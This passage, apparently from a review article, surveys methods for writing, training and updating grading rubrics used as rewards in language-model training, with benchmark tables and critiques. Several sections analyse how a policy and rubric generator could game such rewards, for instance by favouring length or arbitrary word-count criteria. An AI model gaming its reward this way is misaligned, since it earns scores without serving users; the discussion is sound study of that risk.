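$\mathcal{P}_i$ is the set of pairs for that prompt, $\ell$ is the original label and $\hat{\ell}$ is the model's choice. With two answers, the accuracy is 0 or 1, so the rubric has to recover the label. With more answers, it has to recover at least half of the labels, and only the pairs whose labels it recovers enter the training data.

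This test is weak because a random guess passes half the time on a two-answer prompt, and an irrelevant rubric passes whenever the model would have chosen the right answer anyway. The rubric "Is longer" would pass on every pair in the top row of the table.

The data make this more likely. For UltraFeedback, a collection of AI feedback, Liu and colleagues pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. For science and medicine, they generate answers with several open models and use two reward models to pick the best and the worst. Such answers probably differ in correctness, length and much else. Many of the "preferences" also come from other models, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the rubrics may inherit those models' biases. Their instruction-following data should be more informative, because programs check whether an answer obeys the prompt, so a long answer loses if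 it breaks a rule. Liu and colleagues don't search for pairs that separate competing criteria, though some of their sources may contain them.

Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3-8B, one to write a rubric from the prompt alone and one to judge with it. The system, Rubric-RM, chose the preferred answer 70.1% of the time on average across ten tests, or 73.0% with a majority vote over five judgements. The best earlier judge of similar size averaged 61.7%, and an untrained Qwen3-8B that wrote its own rubrics averaged 57.7%. The 12.4-point gain over the untrained model comes from training both the generator and the judge, so it doesn't show how much the rubrics contributed.

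In one published example of a hard rule, the prompt asks for a vivid character in fewer than two paragraphs. Two earlier judges preferred a longer answer that broke the limit, while Rubric-RM listed the limit as a criterion and chose the shorter answer. However, Rubric-RM took that criterion straight from the prompt and did not need to infer it from preferences.

### Training the generator and judge in turn

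Rubric-RM's generator learns by imitating rubrics that passed the filter, and its training doesn't depend on whether its own rubrics help the judge. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, add that feedback. Their system, Rubric-ARM, treats the rubric as a hidden action. The data contain no correct rubric to copy, only a label that shows whether the judge chose correctly after reading the rubric. The generator $\pi_r$ and the judge $\pi_j$ share one objective:

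$$\max_{\theta_r,\,\theta_j} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}[o = o^*]\big], \qquad r \sim \pi_r(\cdot \mid x), \quad o \sim \pi_j(\cdot \mid x, y_1, y_2, r)$$

For a prompt $x$ with answers $y_1$ and $y_2$, $r$ is the rubric, $o$ the judge's choice and $o^*$ the label. Training proceeds as follows:

1. Both models, again copies of Qwen3-8B, first learn from existing synthetic rubrics and judgements.
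2. With the generator frozen, the system writes and stores one rubric per prompt. GRPO then trains the judge, which earns a reward for choosing the preferred answer and another for addressing every criterion in the required format.
3. With the judge frozen, GRPO trains the generator. A rubric earns 1 if the judge then chooses the preferred answer and 0 otherwise.
4. The two phases repeat on a new part of the general-purpose OpenRubrics data.

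The generator isn't given the answers, so it can't simply indicate which one to choose. It can still learn to reward length if doing so tends to raise accuracy. Position is the only irrelevant feature that Xu and colleagues deliberately separate from the labels, which they do by shuffling the order of the two answers while training the judge.

Their reason for training the judge first concerns noise in the updates. Let $p$ be the probability that the judge chooses correctly with a given rubric, and let $u_j$ and $u_r$ be the score functions of the judge and the generator, defined as in Proposition 1. An update multiplies the reward by the score function. If the rubric and the judge's written reasoning are held fixed, the judge's update is $u_j$ with probability $p$ and zero otherwise, so its variance is

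$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{g}_j) = p(1-p)\,\lVert u_j \rVert^2$$

The generator's update varies for two reasons, which the law of total variance separates:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{g}_r) = \mathbb{E}_r\big[p(1-p)\,\lVert u_r \rVert^2\big] + \mathrm{Var}_r(p\,u_r)$$

The first term comes from the judge's uncertainty about a given rubric, and the second from differences between rubrics. Storing one rubric per prompt keeps noise from those differences out of the judge's training. A more reliable judge then reduces the first term for the generator. For example, if $p$ rises from 0.6 to 0.9, $p(1-p)$ falls from 0.24 to 0.09.

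Xu and colleagues also present a theorem stating that early generator updates are noisier than judge updates. It rests on the assumption that

$$\frac{\lVert u_r \rVert}{\lVert u_j \rVert} > \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{1-p+C_1 p}}$$

where $C_1$ measures how much the update varies between rubrics. At $p = 0.6$ and $C_1 = 0.2$, for example, $u_r$ would have to be at least 88% as long as $u_j$. Xu and colleagues consider this mild because both models write texts of similar length. But squaring the inequality and multiplying it out gives the theorem's conclusion, so the theorem adds little to the assumption. In practice the judge also always picks its most likely output when it grades the generator's rubrics, which makes $p$ either 0 or 1 and removes the first term. The remaining noise comes from differences between rubrics, and the generator needs those differences to learn. A judge that ignored its rubric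 would give every rubric the same reward.

The experiments give the ordering some support. Rubric-ARM averaged 74.8% on the ten tests that Liu and colleagues used, and 72.4% when the generator was trained first. Most of the difference came from one test of precise instruction following, where accuracy fell from 41.9% to 24.4%. On the other nine, the average difference was 0.8 points.

Rubric-ARM's lead of 4.7 points over Rubric-RM is more substantial. Policies trained on its choices also improved, though probably in part because their answers were longer. After several rounds of preference training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's win rate on AlpacaEval rose by 18.5 points, or by 7.8 points when adjusted for length.

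### Learning from the hardest pairs

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, look specifically for pairs that the current criteria get wrong. The name comes from support vector machines, classifiers whose decision boundary depends on the examples closest to it. Their method, SVR, keeps one bank of criteria for all prompts and scores answer $a$ against answer $b$ by

$$F(x, a, b) = \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\, w_i\, z_i(x, a, b)$$

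The weight $w_i$ is the general importance of criterion $i$, and $\alpha_i(x)$ is its relevance to prompt $x$, which a small neural network estimates from the prompt's words. The judge supplies $z_i$, which combines a pass or fail for each answer with a bonus of 0.25 for the answer the judge prefers on that criterion, so $z_i$ lies between −1.25 and 1.25. Training adjusts the weights and the relevance network so that $F$ becomes positive when $a$ is the preferred answer.

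Suppose accuracy has a combined weight of 0.4 on some prompt and thoroughness 0.6, and people preferred a short correct answer to a long wrong one. If the judge gives the correct answer 1.25 on accuracy and −1.25 on thoroughness, $F$ is 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, so SVR has ranked the pair wrongly. SVR marks any pair whose score falls below a threshold, including this one, as a support pair. A model then writes new criteria to explain the support pairs, which can separate correctness from length, and training adjusts the weights again.

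The system also creates such pairs. For each support pair, a model writes plausible but worse alternatives to the preferred answer, and the system keeps the one that comes closest to beating it. This might be a fluent, detailed answer with a factual error. The label is correct only if the model followed its instruction to write something worse.

Both steps begin with pairs that the current criteria rank wrongly, or correctly by only a small margin. If every pair in the data came from the top row of the table, "is longer" could rank them all correctly by a wide margin. That would leave no support pairs to expose the mistake of relying on length.

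Sun and colleagues trained SVR on 36,591 pairs from HelpSteer3, a collection of human-labelled preferences. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B wrote and applied the criteria. After three rounds the bank held about 1,000 criteria, and the system applies six of them to each prompt. The main test was RubricBench, a set of 1,147 pairs with human-written rubrics. Superficial features of these pairs often mislead judges. The table gives results with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge.

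| Criteria | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.2% |
| Written by the judge for each prompt | 59.0% |
| SVR with equal weights on the six selected criteria | 64.3% |
| SVR with criteria that describe good answers instead of differences | 73.5% |
| SVR drawing new criteria from all pairs, not only support pairs | 77.6% |
| SVR without the model-written alternatives | 79.0% |
| Full SVR | 82.8% |
| Human-written rubrics | 83.1% |

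Rubric-ARM scored 48.6% with its own judge and 52.0% with GPT-OSS-120B. Training on ordinary pairs apparently didn't prepare it for pairs with misleading features, although its judge is much smaller than the one SVR used.

The weights made the largest difference in these experiments. With the same six criteria per prompt but equal weights, SVR scored 18.5 points lower, only 5.3 points above criteria the judge wrote for itself. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing importance labels slightly improved training, but a model had assigned those labels, while SVR learned its weights from tens of thousands of preferences. Much of what SVR learned therefore seems to be how to balance the criteria, which their wording alone would not show.

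SVR is nearly as accurate as human rubrics, but the two disagreed on 26.8% of the pairs, and each was right in about half of those cases. If their errors were independent, they would disagree on about 28%. In one case, a user asked for a Chinese self-introduction to be polished. SVR ranked a clearly structured list of suggestions higher, while a human-written criterion required the answer to return "a revised self-introduction, not an analysis". Sun and colleagues conclude that the bank lacks a criterion for whether an answer performed the requested task.

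SVR's gains also depend on the test. Across twelve parts of three more general benchmarks, SVR averaged 87.2%, compared with 87.0% for the same judge without a rubric. On the two safety parts, SVR lowered accuracy from 91.4% to 82.8% and from 83.3% to 72.4%. Safety also had the widest gap between human rubrics (92.5%) and SVR (83.8%) on RubricBench. Preference data may contain too few dangerous answers to teach safety criteria, a problem that expert-written criteria don't have.

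### Reusing what experts have written

The simplest way to reuse expert rubrics is to show them to a rubric generator. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) retrieves the 20 HealthBench queries most similar to a new one and gives Qwen3-14B their physician-written rubrics as examples. A smaller model then rates, from 0 to 1, how closely the generated criteria match those that physicians wrote for the new query. The generator scored 0.521 without examples, 0.548 with random examples and 0.558 with similar ones, so most of the gain came from seeing any physician rubrics at all. Turning off the generator's reasoning step raised the score with similar examples to 0.567.

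When the same answers were graded with generated and physician-written rubrics, the rank correlation between the two sets of grades was 0.426 without examples and 0.545 with the examples RubricRAG retrieves. A correlation of 1 would mean that both rubrics ordered the answers identically. By Dhole and Agichtein's stricter threshold, the generator missed 56% of the physicians' criteria without retrieval and 41% with it, but the share of generated criteria pairs that overlapped too much rose from 13% to 17%.

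In one query, a woman in labour at a rural health post that can't perform surgery asks what to do if there are complications. Without examples, the generator wrote ten mostly generic criteria. Five describe good conduct, such as not playing down the urgency, but have negative weights. The positive weights sum to 17 and the negative ones to −17, so an answer that met all ten criteria would score zero. With retrieved rubrics, the generator made this mistake in only one of twelve criteria, and its criteria covered transport and danger signs more thoroughly. Part of retrieval's benefit may therefore come from showing the generator how to word negative criteria. Neither version included the physicians' penalty for recommending manoeuvres that a woman in labour can't perform on herself.

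Similar queries don't always need the same criteria. *From Cases to Criteria* (Deng, Huang and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a request for a hotel room that costs at most $300 in total for two nights, including taxes and fees. A rubric from an earlier hotel query might limit the price per night and ignore fees. A restaurant rubric that counts the service charge toward the total would be more useful because it contains the same underlying requirement.

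Their system, RubricDuo, stores such requirements in a graph. A model breaks each earlier criterion into the requirements it tests, then groups similar requirements into concepts, such as keeping to a budget. Each concept links to the original criteria and queries. For a new query, the system selects relevant concepts, retrieves similar queries with their rubrics, and drafts a rubric from both. It then revises every draft criterion using earlier criteria that share its concept, whatever their subject.

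Deng and colleagues compared the methods on queries they had kept out of the graph. The match columns combine precision and recall against human criteria, and accuracy is how often the better answer wins.

| Source of rubric | RubricBench match | RubricBench accuracy | HealthBench match | HealthBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query alone | 39.1% | 47.1% | 18.8% | 40.0% |
| RubricRAG | 38.1% | 50.7% | 25.5% | 47.6% |
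| RubricDuo | 43.6% | 53.3% | 25.6% | 52.0% |
| Human-written | – | 75.1% | – | 56.1% |

RubricDuo closed 22% of the accuracy gap between query-only and human rubrics on RubricBench. It came much closer to human rubrics on HealthBench, but even those did poorly there, scoring the better, physician-written answers strictly above the deliberately poor alternatives only 56.1% of the time. SVR's 82.8% isn't directly comparable with these RubricBench figures, because Deng and colleagues used a different judge and only 230 of the pairs.

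The graph may not matter much. When an ordinary search by meaning and keywords replaced it, with the same drafting and revision steps, accuracy on RubricBench was 53.0%. The revision step contributed more, adding 3.2 points to the draft's accuracy. Reuse helped less as the generator improved. RubricDuo's lead over query-only rubrics fell from 9.5 points with Qwen3.5-flash to 6.3 with Qwen3.7-flash and 1.0 with Qwen3.8-flash.

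### Dimensions that no earlier rubric contains

Retrieved rubrics can't supply a dimension missing from every earlier rubric, but the generator also reads the new query and can add criteria of its own. A requirement that is new to one subject may also already appear in rubrics for another, like the service charge in the hotel example.

Transfer between distant subjects seems limited, though. When Deng and colleagues gave RubricDuo only RubricBench's general-purpose rubrics and tested it on HealthBench, it recovered 16.9% of the physicians' criteria, compared with 15.5% from the query alone and 23.5% with earlier HealthBench rubrics. The general rubrics apparently contributed few medical requirements, although they raised accuracy from 41.4% to 47.9%.

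These figures don't settle the objection, because a missing criterion may have been absent from the earlier rubrics or present but not retrieved. A direct test would delete every criterion linked to one concept, such as asking about other medicines, and check whether the system still produced such a criterion for queries that need one. RubricDuo's graph would make this test fairly easy.

Preferences can reveal a dimension that nobody has written down, if the answers differ on it and people respond to the difference. Expert rubrics can include requirements that preference data rarely show, such as safety requirements. Combining the two looks promising, because at least one of SVR and the human rubric was right on 96.3% of the RubricBench pairs. That figure is an upper limit, since a combined system would have to pick the right one every time they disagreed to reach it.

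Neither RubricRAG nor RubricDuo uses the answers to be graded when creating a rubric. A retrieved criterion may have separated answers well when an expert wrote it, but every current answer may now meet it.

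## Changing the rubric while the model trains

A generator that reads current answers, such as GPT-4.1 in DR Tulu, can write criteria for the policy's latest mistakes, but it doesn't learn from how useful those criteria turn out to be. SibylSense keeps a record of what worked but doesn't update the generator's weights. Training the generator alongside the policy makes it more likely to write useful kinds of criteria, and may also allow a small model to replace an expensive one.

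The hard part is deciding which criteria are useful. If the generator earned more whenever answers scored higher, it could write criteria that every answer meets. Rewarding it for criteria that separate answers prevents this but still allows arbitrary ones, such as "contains an even number of words". About half of the answers to the insulin prompt would pass, so their scores would have nearly the highest possible standard deviation. The policy could learn to write even numbers of words, the generator could switch to odd numbers, and both would keep earning rewards without benefiting the patient. Preventing this requires evidence that neither model can influence.

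### Criteria that predict correct answers

The firmest evidence comes from mathematics, because each question has a known answer. In *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics*, Sheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) use mathematics to train a generator that writes criteria for the chain of thought, the working a model writes before its final answer. Their method, RLCER, prompts one model to play two roles. As the reasoner, it solves each question several times. As the "rubricator", it reads the question and the working from one solution, then writes criteria with positive or negative scores. A separate model, which doesn't change during training, judges whether each solution's working meets each criterion.

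RLCER treats criterion $k$ as valid if

$$\mathrm{corr}(v_k, z) > 0.2 \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{std}(v_k) > 0$$

Here $v_k$ lists the verdicts on the criterion across all solutions to a question, and $z$ records which of their final answers are correct. The rubricator's reward is the share of its criteria that are valid, plus 1 for using the right format. The reasoner's reward is 1 for a correct answer or −1 for a wrong one, plus a score between 0 and 1 for meeting the valid criteria. A correct answer therefore earns at least 1 and a wrong answer at most 0, so even bad criteria can't make a wrong answer score higher than a correct one.

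The validity test is quite lenient. Suppose four of eight solutions are correct, and four solutions chosen at random meet a criterion unrelated to correctness. The criterion's correlation with correctness would exceed 0.2 in 24% of cases. These chance correlations should average out over many questions, so the rubricator still has an incentive to favor criteria that predict correctness. When all the solutions are correct, or all are wrong, the correlation is undefined and the test can't identify useful criteria.

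Training changed the criteria. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the average correlation between meeting a criterion and answering correctly rose during training, but it stayed flat when Sheng and colleagues rewarded the rubricator only for its format. The reasoner's score for its working fell in the full version and rose in the format-only version, which suggests that the fully trained rubricator wrote criteria that were harder to meet.

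RLCER raised accuracy modestly. Across seven tests in mathematics and other subjects, the 8B model averaged 48.3% with RLCER and 46.9% when trained only on whether its final answers were correct. For a 4B model, the averages were 42.9% and 42.1%. These comparisons don't include a model trained with a fixed rubric. The closest substitute is the version with the format reward alone, which also beat answer-only training on the mathematics tests but ended below full RLCER.

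In another experiment, the reasoner was rewarded only with the score for its working, and its accuracy still improved. Random scores brought no improvement. Sheng and colleagues take this as evidence that the criteria are reliable even without rewards for correct answers. But the answer key still influenced training, because the validity test that determined which criteria counted was based on it.

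### Agreement between rubrics

Open-ended questions have no answer key, so *EvoRubric* uses three signals instead. It again has one model write both the answers and the rubrics. For each prompt, the model writes eight answers and then uses them to write four candidate rubrics. Its input also includes a fixed base rubric and up to ten criteria kept from earlier visits to the same prompt. The new criteria should cover dimensions missing from both.

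A frozen copy of the model from before training first checks each criterion for errors, unsupported requirements and overlap. GPT-OSS-120B then grades all eight answers on the criteria that pass. The reward for a candidate rubric is

$$R_{\text{gen}} = \tilde{\rho} + r_{\text{meta}} + r_{\text{disc}} - p_{\text{num}} - p_{\text{len}}$$

The term $r_{\text{meta}}$ is the share of criteria that pass the check, and $r_{\text{disc}}$ rewards criteria on which the eight answers differ. To compute the agreement term $\tilde{\rho}$, the system takes the correlation between the rubric's scores and the average scores from the other candidates, sets it to zero if it is negative, and multiplies it by the share of valid criteria. The last two terms penalise long lists and long wording.

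Agreement should catch the criterion about even numbers of words, because other rubrics are unlikely to rank the answers that way. But a bias that all four rubrics share would go undetected. They come from the same model, so if that model is biased toward long answers, each rubric may reward length and raise the others' agreement scores. *EvoRubric* acknowledges that consensus doesn't establish correctness.

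The frozen copy is a better safeguard against mistakes that develop during training, although it has only the knowledge the model started with. After an 8B model was trained, three annotators inspected the criteria stored for 20 medical prompts and found 5.1% invalid with the check and 39.1% without it. Factual conflicts accounted for 2.6% of criteria with the check and 15.6% without it. Without the check, the trained model scored 47.8 on the medical benchmark LLMEval-Med, below the untrained model's 49.3.

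The experiments also partly separate the benefit of training the generator from the benefit of changing the rubric. On HealthBench, the 8B policy scored 38.9 after training with fixed rubrics. It scored 41.6 with a changing rubric but no generator reward, although the same model wrote the criteria, so learning to answer could still have affected them. Adding the generator reward raised the score to 45.1. With GPT-4.1 as an outside generator, the score was 42.3, so an 8B model trained to write criteria appears to have been more useful than a much stronger model following instructions.

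Only the candidate rubric with the most agreement can add criteria to the memory. The system removes saturated criteria and, when the memory holds more than ten, the oldest. In one published case about storing insulin, the base rubric covered general storage conditions. Differences between answers led to further criteria on how long particular formulations last, instructions for particular devices, and checking the source of the advice.

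New dimensions apparently became harder to find. The share of the 8B run's stored criteria that were valid, distinct and outside the base rubric fell from 89% after the first pass through the prompts to 75% after the fourth. The final memory for the 20 prompts contained 149 valid criteria, 31 of which repeated a dimension from the base rubric or another stored criterion.

### Training generator and policy against each other

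The similarly named *EvoRubrics* updates the policy and the generator in every training step. They share one underlying model, but each has its own adapter, a small set of extra weights. The generator writes several rubrics from the prompt alone, the policy writes several answers, and a judge grades every answer with every rubric. An answer earns its average score across the rubrics. The generator's reward is a weighted sum of four parts:

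- Discrimination is the standard deviation of the rubric's scores across the answers.
- Diversity is half the average cosine distance between the embeddings of its criteria.
- Alignment is the judge's rating, from 0 to 10 and divided by 10, of the rubric's similarity to an existing one.
- Constructiveness measures whether the new rubric helps the policy revise its answers.

For the last part, the policy revises each answer to follow the generated rubric. Constructiveness is the resulting change in the average score:

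$$C = \bar{S}_{\text{revised}} - \bar{S}_{\text{original}}$$

Both averages are normalised scores on the existing rubric, which HealthBench supplies for the training prompts, and not on the generated one.

*EvoRubrics* calls this process adversarial because, as the policy learns to satisfy the current criteria, the generator has to find others that still separate the policy's answers. The two are only partly opposed, since the generator is rewarded for differences between scores, not for low scores, and both can do well at the same time. This makes the last two parts of the reward important. For example, a rubric that only required an even number of words could earn 0.5 for discrimination, but revising answers to fit it would hardly raise their scores on the physicians' rubric.

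A fully self-supervised version has no existing rubric, so it drops alignment and measures whether a revision improves the answer's score on the generated rubric. Suppose a worthless rubric only checks whether an answer has an even number of words. If half of the original answers pass and all of the revisions do, the average score rises from 0.5 to 1, and the rubric earns 0.5 for improvement as well as 0.5 for discrimination. *EvoRubrics* reports meaningful gains from this version, so its runs evidently didn't collapse into such criteria, but the reward doesn't rule them out. A penalty for moving too far from the original model and an initial round of fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's answers may have helped keep both models on sensible tasks.

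### Updating where the scores are least informative

RLCER, EvoRubric and EvoRubrics update both the policy and the rubric generator, whether or not the current rubric still works. RACE, the method Chen and colleagues use, chooses what to update based on the scores. If the scores in a group of answers differ clearly, RACE uses the group to update the policy. If the scores barely differ because the answers are nearly the same, it skips the group. If the answers vary but their scores don't, it treats the rubric as inadequate and stores the prompt and two of the answers for training the generator.

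RACE trains one Qwen3-8B model, which alternates between the roles of policy and generator. Policy training stops when the share of groups whose scores are all high, tracked as a running average, reaches a threshold that starts at 40%. Generator training stops when the generator's average reward no longer improves noticeably from one five-step window to the next. RACE adjusts these thresholds to keep policy phases near 25 steps and generator phases near 12.

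For each stored prompt, RACE takes the highest- and lowest-scoring answers under the old rubric, $y^+$ and $y^-$, and the difference between their scores, $m_{\text{old}}$. A new candidate rubric gives the same answers a difference of $m_i$ and earns

$$\mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{m_i}{\max(|m_{\text{old}}|,\, 0.05)},\, -1,\, 1\right)$$

Suppose the old rubric scored the two answers 0.10 apart. A new rubric that separates them by 0.05 in the same order earns 0.5, and one that reverses their order by 0.10 earns −1. Differences of 0.10 and 0.30 both earn 1, so a new rubric gets no extra reward for separating the pair more clearly than the old one did.

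RACE also assumes that the old rubric ranked the two answers correctly, even though it selected the group because that rubric barely separated them. When all the scores tie, a fixed rule decides which answer counts as better. About 5% of the stored pairs that Chen and colleagues analysed differed by less than 0.025 under the old rubric. The scores come from a frozen judge with only 1.7 billion parameters, and RACE uses no human labels, answer keys or fixed base rubric to correct it. Apart from the self-supervised version of EvoRubrics, RACE has the least outside evidence of the methods here that train a generator.

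Chen and colleagues tested parts of the system by removing or replacing them. The full system averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks. Updating the policy on every group lowered the average to 70.8, and training the generator on random stored examples instead of rubric failures lowered it to 71.4. Replacing the adaptive schedule with fixed phases of 50 steps lowered it to 71.3. But the fixed phases were also much longer than the adaptive policy phases, which averaged 27.0 steps in the first half of training and 21.4 in the second, so this last result doesn't quite show that the schedule has to respond to the scores. A fixed schedule of 25 and 12 steps would have been a closer comparison.

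Rubrics that identify better answers on a standard test don't necessarily train a better policy. A conventional reward model scored 86.4% on RewardBench2, compared with 49.2% for RACE's rubrics with the small judge. But the policy trained on that reward model averaged only 63.5 on the eight benchmarks.

### Replacing criteria without training a generator

A rubric can also change while its generator stays the same. In the main version of RARE, Tian and colleagues' method for video scripts, each prompt has its own rubric. GPT-5.4 replaces up to three saturated criteria at a time. It compares the eight current scripts, looks for a difference that the remaining criteria miss, and writes a criterion for it. The judge grades the same scripts on the new criteria before the policy learns from them. All other criteria keep their scores.

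In one example, all eight scripts contained the elements the user had asked for, so they all passed the original criterion. Its replacement tested whether the story explained its events. One script kept full marks because its final reveal accounted for the earlier clues. Another got zero because it called its ghost a fear of failure but didn't explain the supernatural events.

A new criterion has the same maximum points as the one it replaces, which keeps the rubric's total constant. But the points then don't depend on the new criterion's importance. If a 7-point criterion on blood sugar monitoring saturated, its replacement would be worth 7 points even if it covered a minor detail.

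Tian and colleagues compared criteria that describe a desired quality with criteria that describe a flaw. On a 100-point scale, the policy averaged 75.8 with flaw criteria, 74.0 with quality criteria and 74.6 with a mixture. In RubricHub, negative criteria lowered the HealthBench score, but RARE's flaw criteria have positive points and give full marks when the flaw is absent. They also describe flaws in current answers, so the generator doesn't have to guess which mistakes will occur.

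Another version of RARE has one rubric of six criteria for each type of video. Five times during training, GPT-5.4 reads a representative script for each of 12 to 16 prompts from the latest three steps. It sorts capabilities into those the policy has mastered, those at its current frontier, and those it can't reach yet. GPT-5.4 then rewrites the requirements for each score on a criterion, making easy ones stricter and turning those that are too hard into visible intermediate steps. The number of criteria and their maximum points stay the same.

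For the insulin prompt, a 2-point criterion might at first give full marks for mentioning low blood sugar. Once most answers mentioned it, the mention could earn 1 point and an explanation of what to do about it could earn 2. If no answer yet contained a sound explanation, the revised criterion might instead reward naming the warning signs. The system accepts a revision only if the judge's new scores for the representative scripts aren't all the same and their average, on a scale from 0 to 1, has changed by no more than 0.35.

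Tian and colleagues tested the effect of a single revision by splitting training into two branches at the first accepted revision for each of the three video types. One branch continued with the old rubric and the other switched to the new one. Both started from the same model and optimizer state and used the training data in the same order. Averaged over the video types, the branch with the new rubric led by 0.12 points after 5 steps and 0.79 points after 20.

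This is better evidence about the revision than a comparison of two complete runs, where many differences can accumulate. However, the experiment covers only the first revision and one pair of branches per video type, so chance may explain part of the gap. GPT-5.4 both wrote the revised rubrics and graded the test scripts, although the grading used twelve separate criteria that never changed.

### Keeping old criteria for later

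RARE has no procedure for restoring a criterion it has replaced, even though many old criteria would still have separated later scripts. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes RuHarness, a system that can restore criteria. RuHarness improves an agent by editing its harness (the instructions, tools, memory and control logic around the model) without changing the model's weights.

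RuHarness looks for patterns in failed tasks and turns them into criteria. A judge reads a record of each attempt without knowing whether it succeeded. It marks each criterion as satisfied, violated or not applicable, and the system then compares these verdicts with the outcomes. A criterion can pass through the following stages:

- An admission check rejects criteria that rarely apply, find no violations in failed attempts, or flag successes and failures alike.
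- During probation, the system collects more evidence on a new criterion.
- An active criterion can guide changes to the harness.
- A criterion becomes dormant when the failures it describes no longer occur. It can become active again if they return.
- The system retires criteria that remain uninformative.

The system ranks active criteria by how well they distinguish successes from failures, how many current failures they cover and how well they predict failure, among other things. It uses a cautious value for each estimate, the 20th percentile of the plausible values. In a simplified version with a uniform prior, a criterion that matched both of 2 failures would get 0.58, while one that matched 18 of 20 would get 0.81. The system uses the ten highest-ranked criteria to guide the next changes. It keeps a change only if it improves the score on a separate set of tasks by more than 0.05.

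Making a safety criterion dormant when every answer meets it would be better than deleting it, because the system could reactivate it if dangerous answers reappeared. But dormant criteria don't guide updates, so policy training could still fail to penalize the first dangerous answer.

With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the agent's model, RuHarness solved an average of 53.7% of tasks that it hadn't used for development, compared with 49.2% for the best competing method and 44.2% for the original agent. With GLM-4.7-Flash, the figures were 38.0%, 32.7% and 24.5%. None of the competing methods used a fixed version of the same rubric, so these results can't show how much the life cycle contributed.

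### What anchors each method

RLCER and RuHarness have the strongest protection against worthless criteria, because the criteria a generator writes don't affect whether an answer is correct or a task is completed. The full version of EvoRubrics relies on existing rubrics instead. EvoRubric's main results use base rubrics written by the untrained model, so its protection comes mostly from frozen models.

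| Method | What changes | Signal for changing the rubric | What stays fixed | Outside evidence | Does the number of criteria grow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCER (February 2026) | One model in both roles | Criteria vary and correlate with correct answers | Verifier | Answer key | No accumulation; new lists for each question |
| EvoRubric (May 2026) | One model in both roles, and a memory | Validity, discrimination and agreement | Base rubric, checker and judge | Frozen models; expert base rubrics are optional | Yes, up to 10 stored per prompt |
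| EvoRubrics (June 2026) | Separate adapters for policy and generator | Discrimination, diversity, alignment and constructiveness | Underlying model and judge | Existing rubrics, except in the self-supervised version | No accumulation; new rubrics each step |
| RACE (October 2026) | One model in both roles, in separate phases | Separation of stored answer pairs | Judge | Only the frozen judge | No, about 5 per rubric |
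| RARE, one rubric per prompt (October 2026) | Policy and saturated criteria | Differences among current answers | Generator, judge and unsaturated criteria | Only the larger models that write and judge | No |
| RARE, shared rubric (October 2026) | Policy and scoring levels | Scored answers to several prompts | Generator, judge and maximum points | Only the larger models that write and judge | No |
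| RuHarness (October 2026) | Harness and pool of criteria | Patterns in failed tasks | Model weights and task objective | Task outcomes and separate validation tasks | The pool can grow; at most 10 guide an update |

### Results against fixed rubrics

Changing rubrics led to better policies than fixed ones in all the comparisons below, but by varying amounts.

| Method | Policy | Test | Fixed rubric | Changing rubric |
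|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoRubric | Qwen3-8B | Average of five tests in medicine, writing and science | 52.90 | 56.28 |
| EvoRubric | Qwen3-14B | Same five tests | 59.05 | 61.13 |
| RACE | Qwen3-8B | Average of eight tests, mainly in mathematics, code, reasoning and knowledge | 71.1 | 73.0 |
| RARE, one rubric per prompt | Qwen3-4B | Video scripts | 71.98 | 75.80 |
| RARE, shared rubric | Qwen3-4B | Video scripts | 72.81 | 73.89 |
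| RARE, one rubric per prompt | Qwen3-4B | BiGGen Bench, general tasks scored from 1 to 5 | 4.152 | 4.259 |
| RARE, one rubric per prompt | Qwen3-4B | WritingBench, scored from 1 to 10 | 8.26 | 8.34 |

Changing the rubric during training didn't alone guarantee an improvement. *EvoRubric* also tested an evolving rubric whose generator was an untrained model of the same size as the policy. With this rubric, the 8B policy averaged only 0.29 points higher than with the fixed rubric, and the 14B policy only 0.02 points higher. In the RACE experiments, RLCER averaged 68.6 and Rubric-ARM 70.8, both below the best fixed rubric's 71.1. RLCER may have been at a disadvantage because many training prompts had no answer key.

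RACE's lead should also be read with some caution because Chen and colleagues ran their own method three times but took the baseline results from earlier reports. On the reasoning benchmark BBH, RACE scored 72.3 with its standard settings, 66.4 with shorter target phases and 63.8 with a lower target for excluding groups. This sensitivity to settings makes it harder to attribute a two-point lead to the general idea of adapting rubrics.

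Human evaluations support RARE more clearly than EvoRubric. Five doctoral students compared 60 pairs of scripts without knowing which method had produced each one. The majority preferred RARE's script in 38 pairs and the fixed-rubric version's in 13, with no clear preference in the other nine. On 50 medical prompts, people preferred EvoRubric's answers 48% of the time and those of a model trained with GPT-4.1's criteria 38% of the time, a difference of only five prompts.

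### More criteria or different ones

The trained generator in RACE didn't write longer rubrics. Chen and colleagues examined its output for 100 fixed prompts at three points in training.

| Training step | Criteria per rubric | Criteria with a concrete expected value | Criteria of 40 characters or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.5 | 10.1% | 20.9% |
| 350 | 4.9 | 14.7% | 10.4% |
| 700 | 5.0 | 18.0% | 9.9% |

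The number of criteria fell slightly, while the share that named a concrete value nearly doubled. These figures cover only rubrics that a program could read, which rose from 73% to 90% of the total, so the three rows describe slightly different sets of prompts. More detailed criteria also aren't necessarily correct or useful.

One mathematics prompt in the sample is to find the largest area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48. At step 50, the rubric covered the perimeter equation, the method, the reason a square is best, the answer of 144, and clarity. At step 350, it included a particular substitution, $y = 24 - x$, and the resulting formula for the area. These criteria are easier to check, but a correct solution by another method could lose points. By step 700, the rubric had five criteria again, covering much the same topics as at step 50. The rubric changed mostly in how precise it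 was and how it divided the solution, so the changes don't add a new dimension.

In RARE, Tian and colleagues fixed the number of criteria by design, and the policy still improved. They also tested an adaptation of DR Tulu's method, which kept every initial criterion and could carry up to five more between visits to the same prompt. It scored 70.4 on video scripts, while using a fixed rubric for each prompt scored 72.0. DR Tulu's criteria may work better in the research tasks they were designed for, but adding criteria wasn't enough to improve results here.

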